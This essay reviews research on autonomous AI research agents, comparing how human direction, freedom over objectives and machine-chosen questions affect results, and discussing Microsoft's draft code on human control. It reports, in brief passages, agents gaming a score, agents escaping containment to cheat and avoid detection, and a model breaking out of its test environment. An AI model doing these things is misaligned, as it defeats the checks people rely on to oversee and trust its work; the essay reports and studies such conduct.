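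Bengio's group expects most investigations to stay within one domain, so people would at least set the scope. The 2026 paper is stricter, since it allows the system to use tools only to reduce error on the question it is answering.

The 2025 paper also warns that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results. The research cycle it proposes has much the same structure, with reducing uncertainty as the goal and people doing the physical work. The paper considers the risk that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and proposes to exclude such tampering from the experiments the system can suggest.

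People can still refuse a proposal, but this protects them only if they examine the proposal first. Gwern warns that the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers, and that a dangerous suggestion may look harmless. A laboratory that approves every suggestion without checking keeps only formal control over the direction of its research.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has proposed restrictions on agents. In September 2026 it published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct to guide the models it develops in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft bans certain actions, and Microsoft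 has asked for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the battery group's agent could finish its analysis only by getting past a block on a restricted database, it would have to leave the analysis unfinished.

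This rule limits the subgoals a model may pursue, no matter who chose the research question. Recent incidents suggest why a developer might want it. In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on tasks people had assigned and tried to avoid detection.

Microsoft could lose some business because of the rule, since a rival's model that ignores such blocks may finish more tasks. The rule could also attract customers who need to know that a model will stop. The draft doesn't yet show which effect is larger, because Microsoft had not used it in training at the time of publication.

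Critics of restriction doubt that developers can reliably produce such behaviour. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven, whether or not their engineers want this. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It adds that companies are deliberately making their systems more agentic because users want this. If training does tend to make AIs more driven, Microsoft would have to train against a tendency that the rest of its training strengthens, and a written rule would not be enough.

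## Does choosing its own direction improve a system's results?

A restricted system could get worse results because people choose worse directions for it than it would choose for itself. Several groups have tested this by running the same system, or similar ones, with different amounts of human direction. People set the scope and the question in all of these studies, so the comparisons cover only the choice of direction, objective and subgoals.

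### Nine agents on one question

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on "weak-to-strong supervision". Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the problem. A weak language model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The aim is for the strong model to end up much better than its teacher. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

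PGR = (P_trained − P_weak) / (P_best − P_weak)

P_weak is the weak teacher's performance. P_trained is the strong model's performance after learning from that teacher, and P_best is its performance after learning from correct answers instead. If P_weak is 60%, P_best is 80% and a new method gives a P_trained of 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work and costing about $18,000. Each agent proposed its own ideas, trained models and sent the results to a server for scoring. The agents also shared findings and code through a forum. Some agents gamed the score, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

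The agents spent many more hours on the problem than the two people did, so comparing two teams of agents is more useful. In the first team, people gave each agent a different starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these directions were deliberately vague. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. The second team had no starting directions. It improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though its score was still almost three times the human score.

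Wen and colleagues found that their agents did worse with more detailed instructions. When the researchers prescribed a workflow of proposing ideas, planning, coding and testing, the agents rushed into full experiments. Without a workflow, the agents first ran small tests to see whether an idea's main assumption held. The researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the results were much worse because many ideas that sounded good didn't work. Both findings come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

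So the agents did best when people set a rough direction and left the method and the subgoals to them.

The agents developed their methods on data about which chat responses people prefer, and the methods did not always work in other settings. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results on code worse. Anthropic then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and saw a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method poorly, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. Freedom to choose methods had helped the agents raise the score that people set as their goal, but that score covered only one kind of task.

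### Why parallel agents converge

The team without starting directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues measured this convergence with Shannon entropy. They had Claude sort every idea into one of 11 families of methods, and at each point in the experiment they calculated

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₁₁ log₂ p₁₁),

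where p₁ is the share of active agents working on the first family, and so on. A family that no agent is working on adds nothing. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is 3.17 bits. If six work on self-training and three on another family, it falls to 0.92, and if all nine choose the same family, it is zero. Entropy collapsed quickly in the undirected team but not in the directed one.

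The measure counts two very different kinds of self-training as the same idea. The experiment also compared only one team of each kind. Because agents on a team read one another's findings, one early success could have led the others to follow it, so the nine agents are not nine independent trials.

Other researchers have found similar narrowing. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics and attributes the loss of variety mainly to how the agents are connected and influence one another. But an agent working alone can get stuck too. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes eight independent runs with the same model and starting point. Their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and each run tended to refine ideas close to the ones it already had. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) suggests that this happens because an agent comes to rely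 on a shrinking set of changes that reliably raise the score, even when they don't improve the underlying system.

Lehman and Stanley identified this problem in searches guided by a fixed score, but it can arise even when an agent is free to choose any direction.

### Human judgement or just variety?

The people who wrote the starting directions may have helped by picking good ones, or only by making the agents' directions different. If only variety mattered, a program could have done the same job by randomly assigning each agent a different family of methods. Wen and colleagues do not report testing this.

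Some of Wen and colleagues' evidence suggests that trying a variety of directions helps. The directions were vague, and the agents succeeded with many that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues ask whether such research needs taste, the ability to judge in advance which ideas are worth pursuing, or only diversity. If experiments are cheap enough, agents can try many directions and use the score to identify the good ones.

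However, asking a language model for a varied list may not be enough. The pool of ideas that Claude wrote in advance was heavily skewed towards a few approaches, especially self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate only reduced the skew. A program would have to enforce the variety, as MAP-Elites does by keeping a separate place for each kind of design. *Fork-and-Flush* is named after an automatic intervention that helps runs move from one group of ideas to another without a person choosing the destination.

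*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) gives human judgement a larger role. It argues that an agent can't tell from a score alone which directions to abandon or which results deserve closer study. Its system, which researches navigation for four-legged robots, sends every such decision to a program that stores one researcher's taste, so that person's judgement shapes the direction even when they are absent.

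### A direct test of human ideas

Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether agents do better when they start from an expert's idea. Teams of five agents, using the newer model Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Each agent could read a survey of earlier research that other agents had prepared.

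Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. In 30 new runs, the agents started with one of these ideas. They had to implement it faithfully before trying to improve it, but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same behaviours, the agents chose their own direction.

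Both groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents on a team five different human ideas didn't help either.

This seems to conflict with the April result, but the experiments differed in several ways:

- In April the agents received vague directions, while in August they received specific ideas.
- The survey may have given the undirected agents in August many of the same starting points that an expert would have suggested.
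- The newer model may have needed less help.
- Convergence may have done less harm because the agents settled on approaches that worked.

The data give some support to the last explanation. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on published work. Across the ten behaviours, the variety of ideas stayed roughly level or fell slightly while scores kept rising, and teams that explored more widely did not get better results. The agents also switched to a different training method on two of the behaviours once that method performed better.

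Chen and colleagues also used a program to add variety. In two extra runs, a language model rejected any proposal it judged not novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas averaged 36 and 41. Both runs matched or beat the usual scores on the agents' target benchmarks. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

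The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while ideas from six researchers closed 20%. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

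Keeping agents apart would be one way to prevent convergence, but it can also worsen their results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a team working on sycophancy, the share of the gap the team closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran this test only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Steering between rounds

People can also change a system's direction as results come in. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) compared a steered run with an autonomous one. In each round, the system tests one hypothesis by writing code, analysing data and searching the literature, then proposes hypotheses for the next round. In steering mode, a scientist can accept one of these, edit it or write a different one, while in autonomous mode the system goes ahead with its own.

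The task was to predict how mutations in a protein's amino acid sequence affect what the protein does. Queen and colleagues tested the predictions on 217 assays, each a set of laboratory measurements on many mutations. They scored the predictions for each assay by rank correlation, which is 1 if the mutations are in exactly the right order and 0 if the order is no better than random.

| Version | Median rank correlation |
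|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent, steered by one expert | 0.551 |
| DiscoveryAgent, autonomous | 0.531 |
| Simple coding agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.530 |
| Simple coding agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 |

The steered run did better than the autonomous run on 134 of the 217 assays, or 62%. The difference was statistically significant across assays, but the comparison included only one run of each kind and one expert. Another expert might have given worse advice, and a second autonomous run might have scored higher.

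The two runs also had different research budgets and used different models to write code. Opus 4.6 wrote the code for the first eight rounds of the steered run, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 wrote it throughout the autonomous run. The simple coding agent scored 0.025 higher with Opus than with Sonnet, though that difference could be due to chance. The steered run's advantage over the autonomous run was smaller, at 0.020. Queen and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the whole advantage to steering.

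If the expert's steering helped, it did so by changing the direction of the research. The expert pushed the system to train a model directly on the measured effects of mutations. The autonomous run instead combined scores from existing models, and remained more competitive on proteins with many related sequences available.

The autonomous version of DiscoveryAgent did well on another task, classifying stars whose brightness varies. It reached 86.2% accuracy, averaged over the classes of star, compared with 83.6% for a model using features designed by experts. The autonomous systems Kosmos and AutoDiscovery also scored lower. Queen and colleagues did not run a steered version.

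They also asked an astronomer, an economist and a biologist to steer longer projects that had no single score. The economist repeatedly had to stop the system from drawing causal conclusions in a study meant only to describe the data. The biologist compared the work to supervising an early-stage graduate student, and often had to edit the system's first hypotheses substantially to make them biologically meaningful. Yet the system itself proposed the biology project's main hypothesis, which later analyses supported: genes that both respond to many other genes and influence many others are more often linked to autoimmune disease.

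These accounts suggest that human direction matters more when no score can reveal a poor choice. But none of the three projects was run autonomously, so the accounts don't show what the system would have found alone.

### When human help matters

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) varied the amount and timing of human help given to their system, which takes a research question and produces a complete paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics with seven levels of human involvement and rated the papers from 1 to 10.

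| Where people stepped in | Mean rating | Valid papers |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4.03 | 8 of 10 |
| Early: literature, hypothesis and experiment design | 4.28 | 8 of 10 |
| Late: analysis, draft and final check | 5.08 | 6 of 10 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 5.03 | 10 of 10 |
| Six key decisions, early and late | 7.27 | 8 of 10 |
| The end of every phase | 4.86 | 7 of 10 |
| Every step | 5.19 | 10 of 10 |

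The best papers by far came when people helped with six key decisions. But when people stepped in only early, when they could influence the hypothesis, the mean rating rose by just 0.25. This is weak support for the idea that a machine mainly needs a person to choose its direction.

On one topic, the system compared eight ways of testing statistical models on small samples. In the autonomous run, all eight produced identical results, and the system wrote the paper anyway. In the run with human help at key decisions, a person told the system to check whether the methods gave different results, and the final paper contained a real comparison. The person had spotted a possible flaw in the experiment but did not change the research question.

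The samples are small, and the ratings cover only the valid papers. Liu and colleagues also give inconsistent counts of human interventions for the best mode, with six in their table and 19 in their text.

Running the system again may provide some of the same benefit as human help. In a separate test on the same ten topics, Liu and colleagues ran the autonomous version three times per topic and kept the best paper. Those papers had a mean rating of 5.62, compared with 4.03 for single runs. They warn against comparing the two figures directly, but the difference suggests that human help partly makes up for unlucky runs.

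In *PaperClaw* (2026), an autonomous run and a steered run both received a rating of 7.0, while another autonomous run stalled before producing any results and received 3.0. The paper concludes that steering mainly improves the weakest runs. However, the runs were on different topics, so their ratings may partly reflect how hard each topic was.

### Letting a machine rewrite the objective

A system can also change how it measures success. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe SAGA, a system they built to do this. They argue that scientists rarely know at the start of a design project exactly what to optimise. A score for killing bacteria, for example, may favour molecules that would make poor drugs.

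SAGA has two loops. People give it a broad goal, such as designing a safe new antibiotic, and usually some initial objectives. The outer loop then works as follows:

1. **A planner** proposes measurable objectives and how much weight each should have.
2. **An implementer** writes a program to score each objective. If it can't find a reliable way to do so, the planner has to revise the objective.
3. **An optimiser** searches for designs that score well. This is the inner loop. In the default version it is an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's, with a language model proposing the new designs.
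4. **An analyser** examines the designs for weaknesses and reports to the planner, which can then change the objectives.

Du and colleagues compared the full system with the optimiser working alone on the initial objectives. In the antibiotic project, the optimiser alone produced molecules with high predicted activity but low scores for resemblance to usable drugs. The full system detected a trade-off between these two qualities and found that many of its best molecules contained chemical groups that the body tends to break down quickly. It added objectives for stability in the body and resemblance to drugs, and the next molecules had a better balance of properties.

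Similar improvements appeared in other projects. In a task to separate a mixture of liquids, a system rewarded only for purity added useless equipment. SAGA added objectives for cost and for the amount of material flowing through the plant, and produced simpler designs that achieved nearly the same purity.

These comparisons favour changing objectives partly because the fixed ones were incomplete. Du and colleagues judged the antibiotics on resemblance to drugs, and an expert could have included one of chemists' standard measures of this from the start. A fairer test would give the optimiser a full set of objectives written by a specialist. The objectives themselves may also have mattered more than changing them during the search, since an older drug-design program produced better results when Du and colleagues gave it SAGA's antibiotic objectives.

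### SAGA with and without people

SAGA can run with three levels of human involvement. In "co-pilot" mode, scientists review both the analysis and the proposed objectives. In "semi-pilot" mode they comment only on the analysis, and in "autopilot" mode the system works alone.

| Project | How autopilot compared with human involvement |
|---|---|
| Antibiotics | All three modes produced drug-like molecules with high predicted activity |
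| DNA sequences that switch genes on in liver cells | Similar overall, with more variety and stability on autopilot |
| Very hard materials | Similar on all five measures |
| Separating liquids | Good designs, but individual scores varied more with less human involvement |

Human involvement therefore made little overall difference in these projects, though it may have made results more consistent when the weights of the objectives were hard to set.

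Du and colleagues also tested some designs in the laboratory. Of 28 potential antibiotics, four reduced the growth of *E. coli* by more than 80% at a high dose, when combined with a substance that helps drugs enter the bacteria. Only one of the four also had little toxic effect on human cells at the dose it needed to work. It was chemically unlike known antibiotics, but Du and colleagues say it still needs to be more potent and enter bacteria more easily.

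They also tested 24 nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, designed to attach to a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. Three of them attached to it. The combined score SAGA developed separated these three from the rest better than any single standard measure, although three successes are few to judge by.

The laboratory tests confirm that SAGA can produce useful starting points for drug development. They don't show that its changing objectives produced more of them, because Du and colleagues did not test designs from the fixed-objective version in the laboratory.

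SAGA's freedom is mainly in choosing objectives. People still choose the question and the range of possible designs, such as small molecules or nanobodies. The new objectives are meant to serve the broad goal that people gave it, so SAGA has less freedom than a system that decides what to discover.

### An expert's objective against the machine's

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, make the missing comparison with an expert's objective. Their system designs programs for solving 3-SAT, the logic problem at the centre of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They wanted programs that could handle large problems, but testing every design on them would take too much computation. The system therefore needed a score that could identify promising designs from less demanding tests.

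A language model wrote many different scoring rules, and the system combined their rankings. Each rule received a weight proportional to

w = max(m, 0) × 0.9^a,

where a is the rule's age in rounds and m measures how well its ranking agrees with those of the other rules. For m, Zhang and colleagues used the median of Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. A five-round-old rule with m = 0.8 has a weight of about 0.47 before the system scales the weights to add up to one. A rule that mostly disagrees with the others has no weight. Another agent could then raise or lower the weights, because agreement is no protection if most of the rules share the same mistake.

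The table shows the largest problem size, in variables, at which the best program solved more than half of the test problems within its budget. The starting program reached 453 variables.

| Objective | After 56 designs | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's fixed objective, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Expert's fixed objective, second run | 640 | 640 |
| Combined machine-written objectives | 905 | 1,280 |
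| The same, without the agent that adjusts weights | 905 | 905 |
| One fixed machine-written objective | 905 | 905 |

The expert's objective led to both the best and the worst final results in the table. It also produced the fastest program, which needed about 68,000 steps on problems with 1,810 variables. The leading program from the system's original search with combined objectives needed 125,000. That search had reached 1,810 variables, somewhat further than the later run in the table. There are too few runs to tell which approach is better on average, and the last run in the table stopped after 62 designs, while the others produced 166.

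The combined ranking avoided a weakness of the expert's objective. The expert's objective ranked one program second because its results followed a promising trend, even though it had run only on problems with up to 320 variables. The combined ranking put that program 172nd. But the machine-written rules did not entirely replace human expertise, since the combination included the expert's objective.

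Zhang and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions on the agents. The agents drifted from the research goal, so the final system kept their roles and the stages of the work fixed. Anthropic's agents had done better without a prescribed workflow, which suggests that how much structure helps depends on the system and the task.

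## Are the questions machines choose worth answering?

In all those comparisons people chose the question, and the systems decided only how to pursue it. Letting a machine choose its own questions is of little use if it chooses trivial ones. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that the most important skill in science is asking the right questions and challenging what one has learned. Wolf was a top student who could predict what an exam would ask, but he became a mediocre researcher who struggled to come up with anything that wasn't already in a book. He calls language models "very obedient students, not revolutionaries", because developers build them to be compliant helpers and test them on questions with known answers.

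One of the essay's examples is CRISPR, which biologists had long known as part of the bacterial immune system. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes, and won a Nobel Prize. Another example is AlphaGo's move 37, a brilliant answer to a question defined by the rules of Go. According to Fortune (2025), Wolf compares asking an original scientific question to inventing the game.

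Part of Wolf's argument is now out of date. Wolf wrote that language models had not created new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, but Anthropic's zeta result has since connected lines of research that nobody had put together. The 2026 proofs weaken the rest of the argument less, because Wolf had expected a model to produce an unusually elegant proof before long and had said it would not count as the kind of breakthrough the essay describes.

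A machine that answers questions cheaply enough might not need research taste, but only if judging its answers is also cheap. Suppose one question in 500 leads to something important, and a machine can answer each for $100. It would find an important result for about $50,000 on average, without knowing beforehand which question would produce it. Someone would still have to recognise that result among the 500 answers, which adds to the cost.

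That judgement covers whether a result is correct, new and important. The sum of two random 50-digit numbers is easy to get right and probably new, but it isn't important because nobody needs it. A computer can check the sum, and a search can show whether anyone has published it. Importance is harder to check because it depends on what a result explains or lets other people do.

### The AI Scientist

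The AI Scientist, which writes machine-learning papers, relies on a language model's own opinion of its ideas. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*, describe how one version works once people have supplied a research area and some starting code:

1. A language model proposes a batch of ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it.
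2. It rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.
3. It searches the literature and discards ideas that closely resemble published work.
4. It keeps the other ideas in an archive and proposes variations on them.

The literature search gives the system some outside evidence of novelty. Nothing comparable checks the interestingness rating.

A more flexible version writes its own starting code. Lu and colleagues gave it the theme of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and submitted three papers it produced, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from AI, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 and would probably have been accepted, while the other two scored too low. Lu and colleagues withdrew the higher-scoring paper, as planned.

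The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. People had also filtered the system's output at every stage, checking that ideas fitted the theme and that the code worked. The system used models from 2025, and Lu and colleagues found that papers by newer models scored higher with their automated reviewer. They list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the common failures.

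### Looking for surprises

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, wanted a rule that did not depend on asking a model what is interesting. People give their system a dataset but no question, and it searches for hypotheses whose test results change a language model's beliefs. For each hypothesis, the system works as follows:

1. It asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts k₁ "true" answers.
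2. It writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the data.
3. It shows the model the results, asks n more times, and counts k₂ "true" answers.
4. It converts the counts into two probability distributions for θ, the chance that the data support the hypothesis:

   prior: P(θ) = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

   posterior: P(θ | results) = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

Beta(a, b) is a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, with mean a/(a + b). Bayesian surprise measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

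BS = average of ln[P(θ | results) / P(θ)], with θ drawn from the posterior.

The system counts a result as surprising only if the mean also crosses 0.5 or lands on it.

Suppose the dataset comes from the invented battery group, and the hypothesis is that extra salt helps cells keep their capacity in the cold. The model answers "true" seven times out of ten before the test and none of the ten times after it. The prior is Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.67, and the posterior is Beta(8, 14), with a mean of 0.36. The surprise is about 2.5, and the result counts because the mean crossed 0.5. If the model had answered "true" all ten times after the test, the mean would have risen to 0.82, but the result would not have counted because the mean would have stayed above 0.5.

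Under this rule, when the model leans towards "true" at first, a result counts only if k₁ + k₂ is no more than n. A model that started with six "true" answers can give up to four afterwards, while one that started with ten must give none. The rule therefore makes it harder for a result to count when it overturns a firm belief, even though that is the kind of discovery Wolf has in mind.

The system arranges hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results above it. It favours branches that have produced many surprises, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. The system found 5–29% more surprises than other ways of searching and did best on 17 of the datasets.

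These surprises are relative to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so a well-known fact could count if the model hadn't learned it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked people with graduate degrees in science or engineering to rate hypotheses from searches that used four different rewards.

| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
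| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The model calling a hypothesis surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The model calling it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The model calling it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise was much better at finding results that surprised people, but it did not find more results that they considered interesting or useful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that surprise and importance are different. Information gain, which Scientist AI would use to rank experiments, also doesn't measure importance.

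### A question from people, a direction from the machine

Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) starts with more guidance, because a scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective. It then chooses which analyses to run and which papers to look for, in cycles of up to ten tasks, and stops when it judges the objective complete. A run lasts up to 12 hours and covers about 1,500 papers.

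In one run, scientists gave Kosmos data on gene activity in mice and asked why neurons in one part of the brain become vulnerable with age. Kosmos noticed that the activity of a gene for a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fat molecules on the inside of a cell's membrane, declined with age. It chose to check whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them had declined too. It then proposed that the exposed fat molecules mark the neurons for removal by immune cells. The researchers who had collected the data had not found this mechanism, and the same pattern appeared in another group's data.

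Experts checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and judged 79.4% accurate. The figure was 85.5% for statements about data analysis and 57.9% for statements that interpreted results. Mitchener and colleagues think the second figure is low because Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. They did not test whether it chose the analyses most likely to lead to something interesting. The system's choices depended on how people phrased the objective, and repeated runs did not always reach the same discoveries.

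A newer laboratory system had more freedom to choose its question. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic agents for autonomous scientific discovery in high-dimensional physical systems*, connected a group of agents to an optical instrument that sends laser light through a fibre. They asked the agents what else the instrument could do, without suggesting an application or a measure of success. One agent proposed that the scattered light, which usually spoils images, might carry enough information to identify an object without forming an image. A second agent objected that the signal might reflect only overall brightness, so the first devised tests to rule that out. The agents ran the experiment under a human supervisor who could veto unsafe actions and correct plans that the equipment could not carry out.

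The signal passed the tests, and a program trained on it identified 77% of handwritten digits and 83% of pictures of clothing. So the agents had posed a question nobody gave them and answered it with a real experiment. It is less clear whether the question was worth asking, because ordinary software recognises more than 99% of the same digits from plain images. The method takes only 256 measurements per object, which could make it valuable somewhere, but Zeng and colleagues did not test whether anyone needs it.

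### Swarms with nothing but a scope

The largest recent experiment with machine-chosen questions comes from Purdue University. In 2026 Gusev and Bernal Neira gave swarms of ordinary coding agents a short description of a scope, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress. The scopes ranged from a single topic in quantum computing to the whole field of mixed-integer nonlinear programming, which covers optimisation problems that combine whole-number choices with curved constraints. Gusev and Bernal Neira told the agents to make original, correct contributions and to put importance and usefulness above the number of results, but supplied no scientific ideas and corrected no results.

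The agents chose the problems, worked on them and had fresh agents review every result. Within a few weeks they produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of experiments in catalysis, which nobody has carried out. Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Subscriptions cost $800 a month. At standard rates, the first four weeks of use would have cost more than $15,000, or roughly $300 for each potential paper or programme.

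Many of the questions came from people. The agents looked for problems in the literature they had collected, and several drafts settle conjectures or answer open questions that other researchers had published. One disproves a conjecture about approximating a class of optimisation problems, with a proof in Lean. Other drafts extend known results modestly. For example, earlier work had shown that when a system of size N exchanges energy with a finite heat bath, a bath of a size proportional to N² is large enough. The agents' draft finds that the true scale is N^1.5 for systems in which two phases with different energies coexist. For N = 10,000, that makes the bath about 100 times smaller, ignoring constant factors.

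People also had some influence on the choice of problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira picked areas close to their own or their colleagues' work. In several runs they named a researcher, and the agents judged relevance by that researcher's interests. They also decided which candidate topics the agents should write up, though they relied on the agents' recommendations.

They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. Most of the material remains unreviewed, and they have not yet confirmed that the Lean proofs establish what the drafts claim. The agents found some errors by reviewing their own work. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems, then found that their checking program had accepted invalid steps, and reduced the number to 203 after repairing it.

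Gusev and Bernal Neira describe most of the output as solid research of ordinary importance, though they say this is based on their own reading, not a measurement. They estimate that a proper review would take about three working days for each of the 53 papers and programmes, or more than seven months for one person. Three days of an expert's time probably costs more than the $300 it took to produce the result. The agents can therefore produce many results cheaply, but someone still has to judge them, now at the end of the work.

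### Did removing people help?

Gusev and Bernal Neira had previously built several generations of tools in which a person directed the research, pointed the AI to relevant papers and checked each result before the work continued. They report that output rose sharply once they removed this supervision, and that the swarms produced in a day what the supervised tools never had. In their view, human involvement had mostly made the agents stop and wait.

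This before-and-after account does not compare the old tools and the new procedure on the same problems with the same models and budget. The structure of the tools also changed, so the improvement may have come from removing a cumbersome workflow, as it did in some runs with automated alignment researchers. Output is a poor measure of success when most of it has not yet been reviewed.

Even if removing people helped, the account doesn't show that the agents chose better questions. A person who picks good questions but takes a day to approve each step will slow a swarm down. The remedy might be to have the person choose the question and then let the agents work alone, which is how people used AI for most of the mathematical results of 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira themselves advise people with ideas to offer them to the agents as suggestions.

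### Ideas before and after the work

An idea can look better as a proposal than it does once someone carries it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas on seven topics in language processing from human experts and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours on each and wrote a short paper. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the main method. Reviewers then rated the 19 projects from human ideas and the 24 from AI ideas without knowing which were which.

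| Mean score, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones on every measure. Afterwards, reviewers gave the human ideas higher scores. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more on all four measures, but the final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The study shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but leaves open whether those ideas were worse than the human ones.

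The study also raises doubts about human judgement. The scores experts gave ideas before the work was done were mostly weak predictors of the scores afterwards. Among AI ideas, the ones experts found most exciting tended to do worse. If experts can't tell in advance which ideas will succeed, a person who vetoes a machine's questions may reject good ones too.

The model in Si's study is now old. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, agents that chose their own direction did about as well as agents that started from experts' ideas. Those agents could test and revise their ideas against a score, while Si's researchers had to carry out an idea as written.

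### A narrow range of questions

Ideas that are reasonable individually may be too similar to one another. As *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, a thousand ideas could each look new compared with the literature and yet follow a handful of templates. A novelty score for single ideas can't detect this.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for such templates. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine language models and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the human and machine ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they proposed.

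Depending on the model, 47–64% of machine ideas aimed to connect separate bodies of research, compared with 12% of human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23–39% of machine ideas and 5% of human ones. Human researchers more often tried to explain a result, measure something or find out where a method fails. Ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 still identified a specific obstacle about as often as human ideas did.

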